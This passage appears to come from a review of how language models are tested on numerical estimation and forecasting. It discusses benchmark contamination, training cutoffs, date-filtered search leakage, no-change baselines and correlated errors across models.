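Even a model that had seen every row of NHANES would have trouble answering a question about a subgroup from memory, because it would have to recall thousands of participants, select those who meet the conditions and average their weights. Results from Plečko and colleagues suggest that models don't absorb survey data so thoroughly. Models they tested on ten public sources about the US population, including a more recent round of NHANES, knew the distributions poorly. One of their methods may understate what the models know. They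 ask a model, for example, whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and compare the probabilities it gives "yes" and "no" with the shares in the survey. A model could know that 20 percent of 16-year-olds have used it and still answer "no" every time, since that is the best guess about any one person.

Web search did not help much either. Hobor and colleagues let four models make up to five searches per question, on 25 questions from each dataset. The models were closer to the truth with search than without it on only 40 percent of matched questions, and 25 percent for NHANES. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled. The models may have found published figures for similar but different groups and relied on them too heavily. The experiment was small, but it supports the claim that most of these statistics were new, since search should have improved the results if the answers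 had been easy to find.

A model that can run code could download NHANES, filter the rows and calculate the exact average in a few seconds, without estimating anything. A test built on public data therefore measures estimation only if the model has no access to the data while it answers.

### New combinations of official figures

Questions about subgroups rarely require a model to choose a decomposition. Sentinel's 29 questions are closer to traditional Fermi problems because they combine quantities that people have little reason to combine, such as the world's concrete production and the volume of the Grand Canyon. A short program calculates each answer from official figures where possible.

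The answer keys are distributions because the program uses ranges for uncertain inputs. In the canyon key, annual cement production is 4.0 to 4.2 billion tonnes, a cubic metre of concrete contains 300 to 400 kilograms of cement, and the volume of the canyon is a single official figure. Sentinel grades each input by the quality of its source, and official single figures get the highest grade. If each range covers 90 percent of the probability, there is a 90 percent chance that the answer is between 0.25 and 0.33 percent of the canyon's volume.

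A key like this avoids claiming more precision than the sources support. It also lets the tester use the Cramér-log score to compare a model's whole distribution with the key. But the range covers only the uncertainty its author thought to include. The canyon key assumes that all cement goes into concrete, although some goes into mortar and plaster. Allowing for that would lower the answer and widen the range. The effect on this question is small in powers of ten, but a wrong assumption could matter a great deal on other questions, and a narrow range in the key would not reveal it.

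The shortcuts also differ from OpenEstimate's. There is no overall average to recall, and a model that recalls both official figures must still select them, convert mass to volume and divide. That requires more choices than adjusting a known average. But a combination that seems novel may already have been published. Journalists and teachers often compare large quantities with landmarks, and someone may have already published a calculation about filling the Grand Canyon with concrete.

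Sentinel's page lists 160 scored runs from May 2026, or five to six per question, and does not name the model that produced the response it publishes. An average score over 29 questions would be imprecise. If individual fp_scores varied as much as Liu and colleagues found on REALFP, the standard error would be about 0.07, so a difference of 0.1 between two models could easily be due to chance.

### Once the questions are public

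Sentinel's answer key is on a public website, along with its sources and the program that calculates the answer. Models trained since May 2026 may have had the key in their training data, and models with web access can look it up. Future questions may not all be new, because Sentinel's review of REALFP treats ambiguous old questions as candidates for rewriting and reuse.

OpenEstimate's published questions have the same problem, but its program can generate more. With 100 possible conditions, there are 161,700 combinations of three. Many would fail the program's checks, but a tester could still draw a new set for every model. Renda and colleagues expect their questions to stay difficult for longer than forecasting questions, which stop being difficult as soon as the outcome is known.

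But the released program can produce training questions as easily as test questions. A developer could generate thousands from NHANES and train a model on them, or could train on such a collection by accident if someone had posted it online. The model would learn the overall averages and the effect of each common condition, and would then do well on combinations it had never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind, in which training on rewritten questions from a test raised scores on the rest of that test. New subgroups from a familiar dataset would therefore offer less protection than a dataset that has never been public.

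## Questions about quantities that postdate training

Keeping a dataset private protects a test only until someone publishes the data. A *post-cutoff question* doesn't depend on secrecy, because its answer became fixed only after the knowledge cutoff of the model under test. The model can't recall the answer, provided that the cutoff is right and nothing has given the model the answer since. For example, a model whose training ended in 2023 can't have memorized how many vehicles Ford sold in the spring of 2024.

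### Building a question

Chuang and colleagues wrote 15 questions about quantities that postdate training, a set they call FUTURE. One gives Ford's sales for the second quarter of 2023 (531,662 vehicles) and asks for sales in the same quarter of 2024, which were 536,050. Writing a similar question today takes five steps.

1. Choose a quantity that somebody will measure and publish regardless of the test, such as sales, passenger numbers or a population.
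2. Name the source and the date that will settle the answer. "Ford's sales" could mean the United States or the world, and agencies revise official figures, so the question has to say which release counts.
3. Confirm that the answer did not exist before the cutoff, even as a preliminary figure. FUTURE asks for Apple's revenue in "Q1 2024", but Apple's first fiscal quarter runs from October to December. Apple had made those sales by the end of 2023, and only the announcement came later.
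4. Freeze the model's answer before the figure comes out. This means saving the response with its date, the exact model version, the prompt and any pages the model looked up.
5. Record the *no-change baseline*, the score of a rule that repeats the latest figure available on the day the model answers. For the Ford question, the rule answers 531,662.

Revisions can cause errors in the fifth step as well as the second. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer show the original numbers. A tester who looks up "last year's figure" long afterwards may therefore use a revised figure that nobody had at the time.

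Most researchers don't follow the fourth step, because waiting for answers takes months. They usually *backtest* instead, which means asking a model about something that has already happened but that it supposedly doesn't know. Because the answer already exists during the test, there is a risk of *leakage*, where the answer reaches the model through a search engine or through later training than the tester assumed.

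Backtesting also affects which questions get written. If someone writing test questions in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published forecasting set, and at least 10 percent in another, revealed their answers in this way. Numerical questions are less prone to this, but they have a related problem when testers write them from news reports. If a company shut down in early 2025, it would have been fair to ask in 2024 for its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. Someone writing questions from the news of late 2025 would not think to ask this. A set built this way contains too few collapses, which inflates the score of any rule that assumes things will carry on as before.

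### Stated cutoffs and release dates

Developers announce a knowledge cutoff to warn users that later information may be missing, without promising that the training data contains nothing newer. Paleka and colleagues note that the date may describe only the first stage of training, while examples collected later contain more recent information. They also note that some developers, such as Mistral, give no date.

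The main example is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with an official cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the prompt said that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, in San Francisco. The press had already discussed a visit in October, so the model could have guessed the date, and its answer doesn't prove leakage. But because the reply depends on what the prompt says about the cutoff, testers can't establish a cutoff by asking the model what it knows.

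A model can also receive information after training through the hidden instructions that a company adds to every conversation. Anthropic reportedly included Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration in the instructions for its Claude website, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

The release date is a safer bound than the stated cutoff. Most developers leave a model's weights unchanged after release, so the weights can't contain anything that happened later. Chuang and colleagues used this bound for the Mistral models, taking the date when the company uploaded each one. They left a model uploaded in April 2024 out of FUTURE for that reason. This rule excludes all questions from the months between cutoff and release. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff may be enough, but note that developers now release models sooner after the cutoff,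 so the two rules increasingly give the same date.

Ignoring a model's training cutoff can change its score a great deal. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, which has a stated cutoff of August 2025, on 120 questions about news events without a search tool. The model got 69.2 percent right. Removing every question whose forecasting period began before the cutoff lowered its accuracy to 52.7 percent. The published percentages are consistent with 55 remaining questions, which implies that the model got about 83 percent of the removed ones right. Some of the removed questions may have been easier, so the 30-point gap between the removed and remaining questions is an upper estimate of what recall contributed.

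### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model could set its knowledge aside on request, testers could use decades of old statistics instead of waiting for new ones. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and roughly 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had been settled before any model's cutoff, and the rest were settled after every model's cutoff. The models were prompted to use only information from before 1 January 2023.

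The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability a model gives and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap in accuracy between the two groups of questions, whereas it would have closed the whole gap if it had worked.

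Li and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that the remaining gap arose because the newer questions were harder. Human forecasters on the site found the two groups about equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. Each model also got worse at its own cutoff rather than at a common date. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204, while a DeepSeek model with a later cutoff scored 0.136. On questions that were new to both, the DeepSeek model did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

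Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem. When the models were given the instruction, more than 98 percent of their reasoning did not mention anything after the date in the prompt. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later information least often, but their remaining gap was larger, at 0.086 against 0.064 for the others.

The gap was 0.111 for geopolitics but only 0.010 for business, perhaps because training text covers elections and wars far more heavily than quarterly results. The small gap for business is mildly encouraging for numerical questions about sales or prices. However, Li and colleagues tested no numerical questions, and a model can benefit from having seen a figure without remembering it. For example, knowing only that a company had a terrible year would move the model's estimate in the right direction.

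### Search results that reveal the outcome

Models that forecast in practice can usually search the web, so testers often let them search during a backtest, with the search engine set to return only pages from before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well this date filter works. They took 393 settled questions from Metaculus, searched Google for pages dated before each question opened, and had a language model grade about 39,000 results for information from after the opening date. They repeated the test with DuckDuckGo.

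| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hints at the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

The grading model gave the same grade as human reviewers on 76 percent of a sample of pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, so the percentages are approximate.

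Some pages keep their original date while their owners update them. A database of missile launches from 2017 came up in a search limited to 2021, but it listed launches up to 2023. An old article may also have a sidebar of current headlines, and some pages have the wrong date. One page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. These faults are especially damaging for numerical questions, because a model asked how many missiles a country would launch could count them in the database.

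El Lahib and colleagues tested how leakage affects forecasts by giving a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it, the score improved to 0.108. They chose these questions because the search had turned up the answer, so the result shows how much leakage improves scores when it occurs, not how much it inflates scores on a typical test.

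Another option is to have a second language model read each search result and discard anything that mentions a later date. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan et al., 2026) compared using both filters with date filtering alone, testing four models on 300 multiple-choice questions. Scores were 41 to 45 out of 100 without search, 56 to 61 with both filters, and 72 to 73 with the date filter alone. Removing leaked information doesn't explain all of the 13 to 16 point drop from adding the second filter, because that filter threw out well over half of the results, including harmless ones such as schedules of future events. In a separate check of 10,000 results that passed both filters, 1.37 percent still contained later facts.

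Neither filter removes subtler traces of hindsight. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute ranked near the top. The pages may be genuine and correctly dated, but a search engine in 2018 would probably have ranked them lower. The cleanest solution is to limit the search tool to a fixed collection of articles published before the period the questions cover.

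### The no-change baseline on FUTURE

Chuang and colleagues tested nine models on the FUTURE questions, most with training cutoffs in 2023. They argue that the models couldn't have relied on memorization and so had to reason from what they knew about the world. But every question supplies the previous figure, so a model could answer by repeating it, without memorization or reasoning. The table shows the error this would produce, as a percentage of the true figure.

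| Quantity | Figure supplied | True answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York area population | 18,937,000 | 19,034,000 | 0.5% |
| US unemployment claims | 232,643 | 231,154 | 0.6% |
| Ford vehicle sales | 531,662 | 536,050 | 0.8% |
| Apple revenue ($ billion) | 117.2 | 119.6 | 2.0% |
| Average US house price ($) | 505,300 | 519,700 | 2.8% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison students | 50,633 | 52,097 | 2.8% |
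| US GDP ($ billion) | 27,454 | 29,017 | 5.4% |
| US airport passengers (million) | 638.5 | 677.7 | 5.8% |
| PlayStation Network users (million) | 108 | 116 | 6.9% |
| New Jersey June temperature (°F) | 67.8 | 73.6 | 7.9% |
| Tesla revenue ($ billion) | 23.3 | 21.3 | 9.5% |
| US Olympic medals | 113 | 126 | 10.3% |
| Tropical forest lost (million acres) | 10.13 | 9.10 | 11.3% |
| US satellites launched | 85 | 111 | 23.4% |
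| PlayStation 5 sales (million) | 3.3 | 2.4 | 37.5% |

For Ford, the no-change answer is 4,388 vehicles too low, which gives a log error of −0.004 and an fp_score of 0.999. The only model response to this question printed in the paper is 564,250, which is more than six times as far from the true figure.

Over all 15 questions, repeating the supplied figure gives an average normalized error of 0.085. The two best models, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B, scored 0.08 using the median of 30 answers. Four others scored 0.09, GPT-3.5 scored 0.10, and the remaining two scored 0.54 and 0.61. The standard errors for the best models are around 0.03, so none of them did detectably better than repeating the supplied figure. On the coarser fp_score, repeating the figure would average 0.99.

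The weakest model, Mistral 7B, illustrates how a model can do worse than copying. Asked for Tesla's revenue, it answered 0 in 9 of its 30 attempts because it considered the question unanswerable. In another attempt it assumed growth of 50 percent a year, applied it twice for a single year, and then got the multiplication wrong. The answer nearest its median was 25.7 billion dollars, which is off by 21 percent, against 9.5 percent for no change. (The temperature question has a separate flaw. Percentage errors make no sense for a scale with an arbitrary zero, and the same miss would be 14 percent in Celsius.)

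Leaving out last year's figure would turn the Ford question back into a Fermi problem. A solver could start from the number of American households, how often they replace a car and Ford's share of the market. The fair baseline would then be any earlier sales figure the model can reproduce from its training data, as with recalled averages on OpenEstimate.

### Two elections

The other set from Chuang and colleagues, ELECPRED, has 51 questions, one for each US state and Washington, D.C. In each, the model is given the Democratic share of the vote there in every presidential election from 1976 to 2020 and must predict Kamala Harris's share in 2024. The best models had an average error of 0.05. In Alabama, where Harris received 34.1 percent, a guess of about 36 percent would have an error of that size.

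Chuang and colleagues don't report a no-change baseline, and the only 2020 result they print is Alabama's 37 percent. Using that figure as the 2024 forecast would give an error of 0.085. Nationally, the Democratic share fell from about 51 percent in 2020 to about 48 percent in 2024. Repeating each state's 2020 share would therefore have been off by roughly 5 or 6 percent on average, so the best models probably did only about as well as that rule.

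The researchers also ran a version for Germany's 2025 election, asking for the Social Democrats' (SPD) vote share in each of the 16 states. Errors were much larger, ranging from 0.55 to 1.11 with the median of repeated answers. Chuang and colleagues suggest that models know less about countries other than the United States. A simpler explanation is that most of the difference between the American and German results could come from how much the vote changed in each country. The SPD fell from about 26 percent nationally in 2021 to about 16 percent in 2025, so a forecast of no change would have been around 60 percent too high.

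In the German test, GPT-4's most common answer had an error of exactly 1.00, with no variation between resamples. Replying 0 for every state would produce the same result, so this looks like a refusal to answer.

### QuantSightBench

Qin and Andriushchenko released a much larger numerical test, QuantSightBench, in April 2026. An automated pipeline generated its 1,000 questions from news articles. The pipeline kept only questions with a numerical answer and was supposed to discard any that a model could answer by recall or simple calculation. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter concern business, finance and technology, and the rest cover subjects such as politics, transport, sport and crime.

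Models had to give a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the answer, under three settings:

- the question alone
- the question with a short background text
- the question with a search tool that could reach only a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles

The background articles date from January to August 2025, before the questions resolved, so they can't report the answers. Results from a live search engine could.

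None of the 11 models reached 90 percent coverage with the search tool. The best was Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.1 percent, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4, GPT-5.4 with 75.3 and GPT-5.1 with 74.6. Two Chinese models with published weights had the lowest coverage, GLM-4.7 with 62.7 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 with 61.5. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the shortfall from 90 percent is far too large to be chance, but chance could explain the order of the second, third and fourth models.

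The models responded to the confidence level in the prompt, unlike the small models in FermiEval. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 80, 90 and 95 percent ranges, the three models they tested widened their ranges each time, though not by enough. When the prompt gave no level, coverage fell from 75 to 68 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 74 to 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

The average interval scores suggest some misses were large. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 averaged about 7 on the logarithmic version of the score. A range from 50 to 200 that contains the true value scores only 1.4 in natural logarithms, or 0.6 in base 10, so most of that average must come from penalties for misses unless the typical range was enormously wide.

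#### Large numbers

Coverage fell as the true answer grew. For answers between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80 percent. For answers above 100,000, most had coverage below 65 percent, and several were below 50 percent. Interval scores were also much worse in this range, reaching 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models lack a good sense of scale for very large quantities.

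That may be right, but part of the pattern probably has more mundane causes. Small answers are easy to cover, since a range from 1 to 10 includes every answer in the lowest band and doesn't look absurdly wide for a count of, say, arrests or goals. Large answers make unit mistakes more likely. If the key says 15,000,000 and a model gives a range of 12 to 18 because it is answering in millions, it misses by a factor of nearly a million. In natural logarithms, the penalty for that one answer would be about 270 points, which would add 2.7 to the average of a hundred questions. Counting the misses close to a factor of a thousand or a million would show how much of the decline comes from units.

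#### Search and reasoning effort

Qin and Andriushchenko report that background text generally helped and that the search tool helped further, mostly for the weaker models. Their figures suggest that search may not have improved coverage for some stronger models. Coverage for GPT-5.1 was 74.6 percent with search and 76 to 78 percent with only the background text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 68.0 percent with search and 70 to 73 percent without it.

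Those ranges come from a separate comparison of how long the models reasoned, which used the background text without search:

| | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Opus gained seven points of coverage from more reasoning, and its interval score also improved. Sonnet and Gemini gained two or three points, and any gain for GPT-5.1 could be due to chance. More reasoning should have produced more consistent gains if the questions mainly required decomposition and arithmetic. It would help less if they mainly required knowing the latest figure and how much it tends to change, though it could still help a model notice that its range was too narrow. That may explain the result for Opus.

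The researchers also find that models give wider ranges on questions where their estimates are worse, and take this as a sign that models have some awareness of difficulty. But the measurement would produce much the same pattern without any awareness, because it uses the midpoint of the range as the estimate. If the true value is 100, a range from 50 to 200 has a midpoint of 125, which is off by 25 percent, while a range from 10 to 1,000 has a midpoint of 505, which is off by 405 percent. Both ranges are centred on the true value on a logarithmic scale, and the second estimate looks worse only because its range is wider. The models also gave a median for each question, which would have made a better estimate.

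#### The date of an article and the date of a fact

Qin and Andriushchenko print three sample questions. One asks what annual sum developed countries had agreed to provide to developing countries for climate action by 2035. Governments settled on the answer, 300 billion dollars, at the COP29 summit in November 2024. Another asks how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of Air India Flight 171, and the answer is 260. The plane crashed in June 2025, and news outlets reported the death toll within weeks.

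Both answers were already fixed by September 2025. An article from that autumn may well have mentioned both numbers, but articles can report older facts. Whether a model could have recalled the answers depends on its training cutoff. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-5.1's cutoff is September 2024, before either event. Chi and colleagues list August 2025 for GPT-5.4, after both events. The searchable articles cover January to August 2025, so every model that used the search tool had a good chance of finding both answers.

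The third sample question is about the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025, and its answer is 117.6 million ounces. Full-year figures are unlikely to be final by the following January, so this number is probably a forecast, and it may have been published before the question's forecasting period began.

The three examples show that the pipeline's filter let some of these cases through, but they can't show how common the problem is among the 1,000 questions. Ma and colleagues found a milder case in their own test, where a report on a race in Monaco was dated earlier than the recorded date of the result. Checking when each answer first appeared in print is tedious, but nothing else in the procedure will catch these cases.

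Qin and Andriushchenko accepted models with a documented cutoff before September 2025, which leaves no buffer for GPT-5.4. Ma and colleagues assign GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro dates in February and March 2026, which appear to be their release dates. Every question in QuantSightBench had been resolved by then, so under a stricter rule that used these later dates, none would count as new for these three models.

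Leakage would, if anything, hide some of the models' overconfidence, so it would not undermine the finding that they are overconfident. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro knew or looked up the answers to a tenth of the questions and covered all of those. Its coverage on the rest would be 77 percent, compared with 79 percent overall. Leakage is a bigger problem for comparisons between models. Qin and Andriushchenko observe that newer models from the same company mostly did better than older ones, which could mean that they forecast better or that they had been exposed to more of the news.

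QuantSightBench doesn't report a no-change baseline either. Many of its questions, such as those about a single court case, have no previous value to repeat, but for sales, prices and populations one could take the latest figure and add a margin based on past changes. On FUTURE, 13 of the 15 true answers (87 percent) fall within 15 percent of last year's figure. That margin benefits from hindsight and the questions are different, so this doesn't show that such a rule would beat Gemini, but it is a serious competitor. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared forecasting systems on yes-or-no questions and included a rule that used only market prices and historical frequencies, with no language model. Only one of the four systems compared beat that rule overall by more than chance could explain.

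### Uncertainty that reasoning can't remove

The number of beans in a jar is fixed before anyone guesses, so a solver can get as close to it as they like by measuring the jar more carefully and modeling more realistically how the beans pack. But Ford's sales for next spring depend on strikes, interest rates and competitors' prices that nobody knows yet, so even a perfect reasoner with all the available evidence would be off by some amount.

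This makes point estimates of future quantities a blunt measure of reasoning. If the unpredictable part has a typical log error of w and the model's own mistakes add an independent error of m, the total is

√(w² + m²)

If w is 0.05, close to the typical year-to-year change in FUTURE, a perfect forecaster would have a typical error of 0.050. A forecaster whose reasoning adds an error of 0.02, or about 5 percent, would have a typical error of 0.054. Even if both answered the same questions, they would need about a hundred before the difference in their squared errors reached twice its standard error. With the beans, w is zero, so the same 5 percent is the forecaster's whole error.

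Scoring ranges reduces the effect of bad luck. A forecaster who reports honest 90 percent ranges will cover 90 percent of the answers in the long run, however unpredictable the world is, so QuantSightBench rightly attributes the shortfall in coverage to the models. But a model can achieve good coverage by matching its ranges to how much a quantity tends to vary, without reasoning its way to an estimate, as the rule of plus or minus 15 percent demonstrates.

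Testers can also choose quantities that are already settled but unpublished. The population of New York in mid-2024, for example, was settled long before the Census Bureau estimated it. A question about such a figure is new to the model but doesn't require a forecast. The best candidates would be figures without a close predecessor, because the model can't apply the no-change rule to them.

### Results of new experiments

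Scientific experiments nearly meet these conditions. Their outcomes depend more on how nature works than on future events, and it is possible to choose experiments that have not been done before. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, contains 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology studies that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. Subject experts described each experiment without its result and asked what the researchers had found. The models could not search the web.

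About 113 of the questions (28 percent) ask for a number. An expert set an acceptable range for each, based on the precision of the measurement and how much such experiments vary. An answer counts as correct only if it falls within that range. Other experts checked that no range was so wide that a near-random guess would succeed.

Over all question types, the 15 models got between 14 and 26 percent right, and human experts about 20 percent. Sehwag and colleagues report that the numerical questions were harder than the multiple-choice questions and those that ask for a written description. They plot the numerical results separately but don't discuss the individual figures or say how far off the wrong answers were. A model could be within a factor of two on every numerical question and still fail most of them, so the low accuracy doesn't mean that models are poor at estimating the order of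 magnitude of laboratory results.

Across the whole set, the human experts were much better than the models at judging which results were predictable. The experts got about 80 percent right on questions they considered feasible to answer without running the experiment, and about 5 percent on those they considered infeasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent regardless of how they rated feasibility or their own confidence. The questions that the experts considered feasible are the most useful for testing reasoning, because a wrong answer to one of them can't be attributed to an unpredictable experiment.

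In SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues say that March 2025 is later than current models' training data, but they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025. The release-date rule would exclude any study published before those releases, including the August 2025 study they use as an example.

### Expiry

Every set of post-cutoff questions stops working once developers train models on later text. Chuang and colleagues say that FUTURE and ELECPRED suit only models with cutoffs before 2024, and they printed all the answers in their paper. QuantSightBench likewise no longer works for any model trained on text from 2026.

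The newest models have the fewest usable questions. When Chi and colleagues applied each model's cutoff to their 120 questions, 118 seem to have remained for GPT-4o, whose training data ends in 2023, and only 55 for GPT-5.4. A fair comparison between two models can use only questions that are new to both, so the later cutoff determines how many are left.

Ma and colleagues keep old questions but use each one only for models whose training cutoff precedes it. The old questions can still be used to compare older models, but they can't test a model trained on the answers. Testers can instead keep writing new questions, which takes little work for a set like FUTURE because Ford publishes another sales figure every quarter. However, scores from different quarters aren't directly comparable, because some quarters are harder to predict than others. A tester can partly correct for this by reporting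 how much each model improves on the no-change baseline for the same quarter.

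## What patterns of error show about recall and reasoning

A score shows how far off a model's answers are, but not how the model reached them. Testers can learn more by asking the same question many times. Language models pick each word partly at random, so the answers can differ. Testers can then see whether the answers scatter around the truth or cluster around one wrong number.

### Splitting the error

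Fortuna and Bertalanič split the log error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions. The second part, c, is how much its average error on one question differs from μ, so it is the same for every answer to that question. The last part, u, varies from answer to answer. Suppose a model answers three questions twice each, with these log errors:

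| | First answer | Second answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Question 2 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Question 3 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

The averages sum to zero, so μ is 0 and the values of c are +1, −2 and +1. Their variance, A, is (1 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2. Every answer is 0.5 away from the average for its question, so the variance of u, B, is 0.25. The shared fraction of the variance is

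ρ = A ÷ (A + B) = 2 ÷ 2.25 = 0.89

Averaging the two answers removes u but not c. The mean squared error falls from 2.25 to 2, but the mean absolute error stays at 1.33 because both answers to each question are wrong in the same direction. With N independent answers per question, the expected squared error of their average is μ² + A + B ÷ N, so it can't fall below μ² + A however many answers are averaged.

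Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models, usually about 350 per model for each of the 529 usable REALFP questions. In the median model, the correlation (ρ) between errors in repeated answers to the same question was 0.906. Measured by squared error, thirty answers were therefore equivalent to only 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10, independent ones. Combining thirty answers reduced the average absolute log error (capped at 5) by 1.7 percent in the median model and 5.4 percent in the best case. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79 percent.

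A high ρ means that a model is consistent, which can result from either recall or reasoning. A model can have a high ρ because it recites a wrong number or because it works every problem out but always confuses cement with concrete. Even identical answers don't show that a model has the relevant knowledge. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, dropped questions about historical dates and celebrities' ages because the models looked up or remembered the answers and gave nearly the same one each time. But Llama 3.3 70B also gave practically identical answers to a typical REALFP question, and its median error was a factor of 25.

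### Why different models make the same errors

The models also make similar errors. If one model's answers to a question are far too high, another's usually are too. Two models' average errors on each question correlate at 0.60 to 0.69, even after Fortuna and Bertalanič remove a general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

Shared training text would explain why many models make the same error. If a widely copied web page gives a wrong figure, many models may have learned it. But a mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, and so would an ambiguous question that every model interpreted differently from the person who wrote the key. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that they cannot identify the cause from their data.

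Models from the same family, which presumably share more training data, were hardly more alike than models from different families (correlations of 0.833 and 0.825, before any adjustment). This suggests that the similarity comes from something all the models have in common, such as the public web or the questions themselves, rather than from any one developer's data. Bad answer keys don't seem to be the main cause, since removing the 29 questions the audit flagged lowered the typical shared error by only 5.3 percent, though the audit can't have caught every bad key.

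For comparison, the correlation between models was about 0.40 on the marble-counting questions, which are clear and have answers found by counting. This might mean that much of the agreement on REALFP comes from its questions and answer keys, but 15 questions are too few to be confident.

Models that misread a question in the same way can make highly correlated errors. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* asked models how strongly each of several features affects an outcome, such as a home's price, when the other features stay the same. The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 between repeated answers, between paraphrased prompts and between models from Anthropic and Google. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Much of the error arose because the models all answered a slightly different question, reporting how the outcome varies with each feature without holding the others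 constant. For example, homes with more rooms cost more, but partly because they are larger.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on tests with a fixed set of possible answers and found that the more accurate ones were more likely to make the same mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

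### Drift toward the middle

A solver with only a sense of typical size would give middling answers to every question. All 15 models showed some of this tendency. On average, each overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion. The median model switched from overestimating to underestimating at about two million.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measure the drift by fitting a line to the log errors. The slope ranges from −0.21 to −0.48, so the log error falls by 0.21 to 0.48 for each tenfold increase in the true answer. A model with a typical slope of −0.37 would overestimate a quantity of 1,000 by a factor of about 17 and underestimate a quantity of a trillion by a factor of about 130. A perfect estimator would have a slope of 0, and a program that always answered two million would have a slope of −1.

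A good reasoner with poor evidence should also shade an estimate towards typical values, because an extreme result is more likely to contain a mistake, so the drift does not show that the models' answers are about one third guesswork. The drift also explains only 17 percent of the variance of c in the median model, and most of the shared error is specific to each question. For a program with one fixed answer, the drift would explain all of the variance.

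Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted the best straight-line correction to nine tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest. The correction moved the estimates closer together, whereas it would have spread them out if the drift were just excessive caution. This happens when estimates contain large errors unrelated to the size of the quantity. With such errors, very high estimates are usually too high, even though very large quantities usually get estimates that are too low. The drift may therefore be largely a by-product of big errors on individual questions, whatever their cause.

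Mistakes in the answer key can add to the apparent drift, because a listed answer that is far too high makes a correct estimate look low. These mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though. If the true answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the listed answers would typically have to be off by a factor of nearly 100 to produce even a slope of −0.2.

*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) finds that models internally represent numbers on a compressed scale, somewhat like the logarithmic one that people seem to use. But a logarithmic scale treats a doubling the same way at a thousand as at a trillion, so by itself it wouldn't pull estimates toward a million.

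Food provides a cleaner test, because twice the weight of a food always contains twice the energy. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026) gave models a food's weight and asked for its energy. The models restated the weight correctly, but their estimates rose too slowly as it increased. With one prompt, doubling the weight would multiply the estimate by between 1.46 and 1.97. The estimates tended toward the energy in 100 grams, the amount nutrition tables normally use. When the prompt supplied the density needed for the conversion, six of the seven models applied it correctly. The most likely explanation is that a remembered number interferes with a calculation most of the models can do. This explanation is harder to test on REALFP, because nobody knows what the remembered number would be.

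### Debate and varied prompts

Discussion among copies of a model barely reduced their error, which suggests that the errors were mostly not careless slips. Fortuna and Bertalanič put copies of the same model into teams of five and let them see each other's answers and revise twice. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93 percent, but the shared variance, A, changed by less than 1 percent in the median model. The average error was 2.28 orders of magnitude for one copy, 2.25 for five averaged copies, and 2.23 after the discussion, which took fifteen times as much computation as a single answer.

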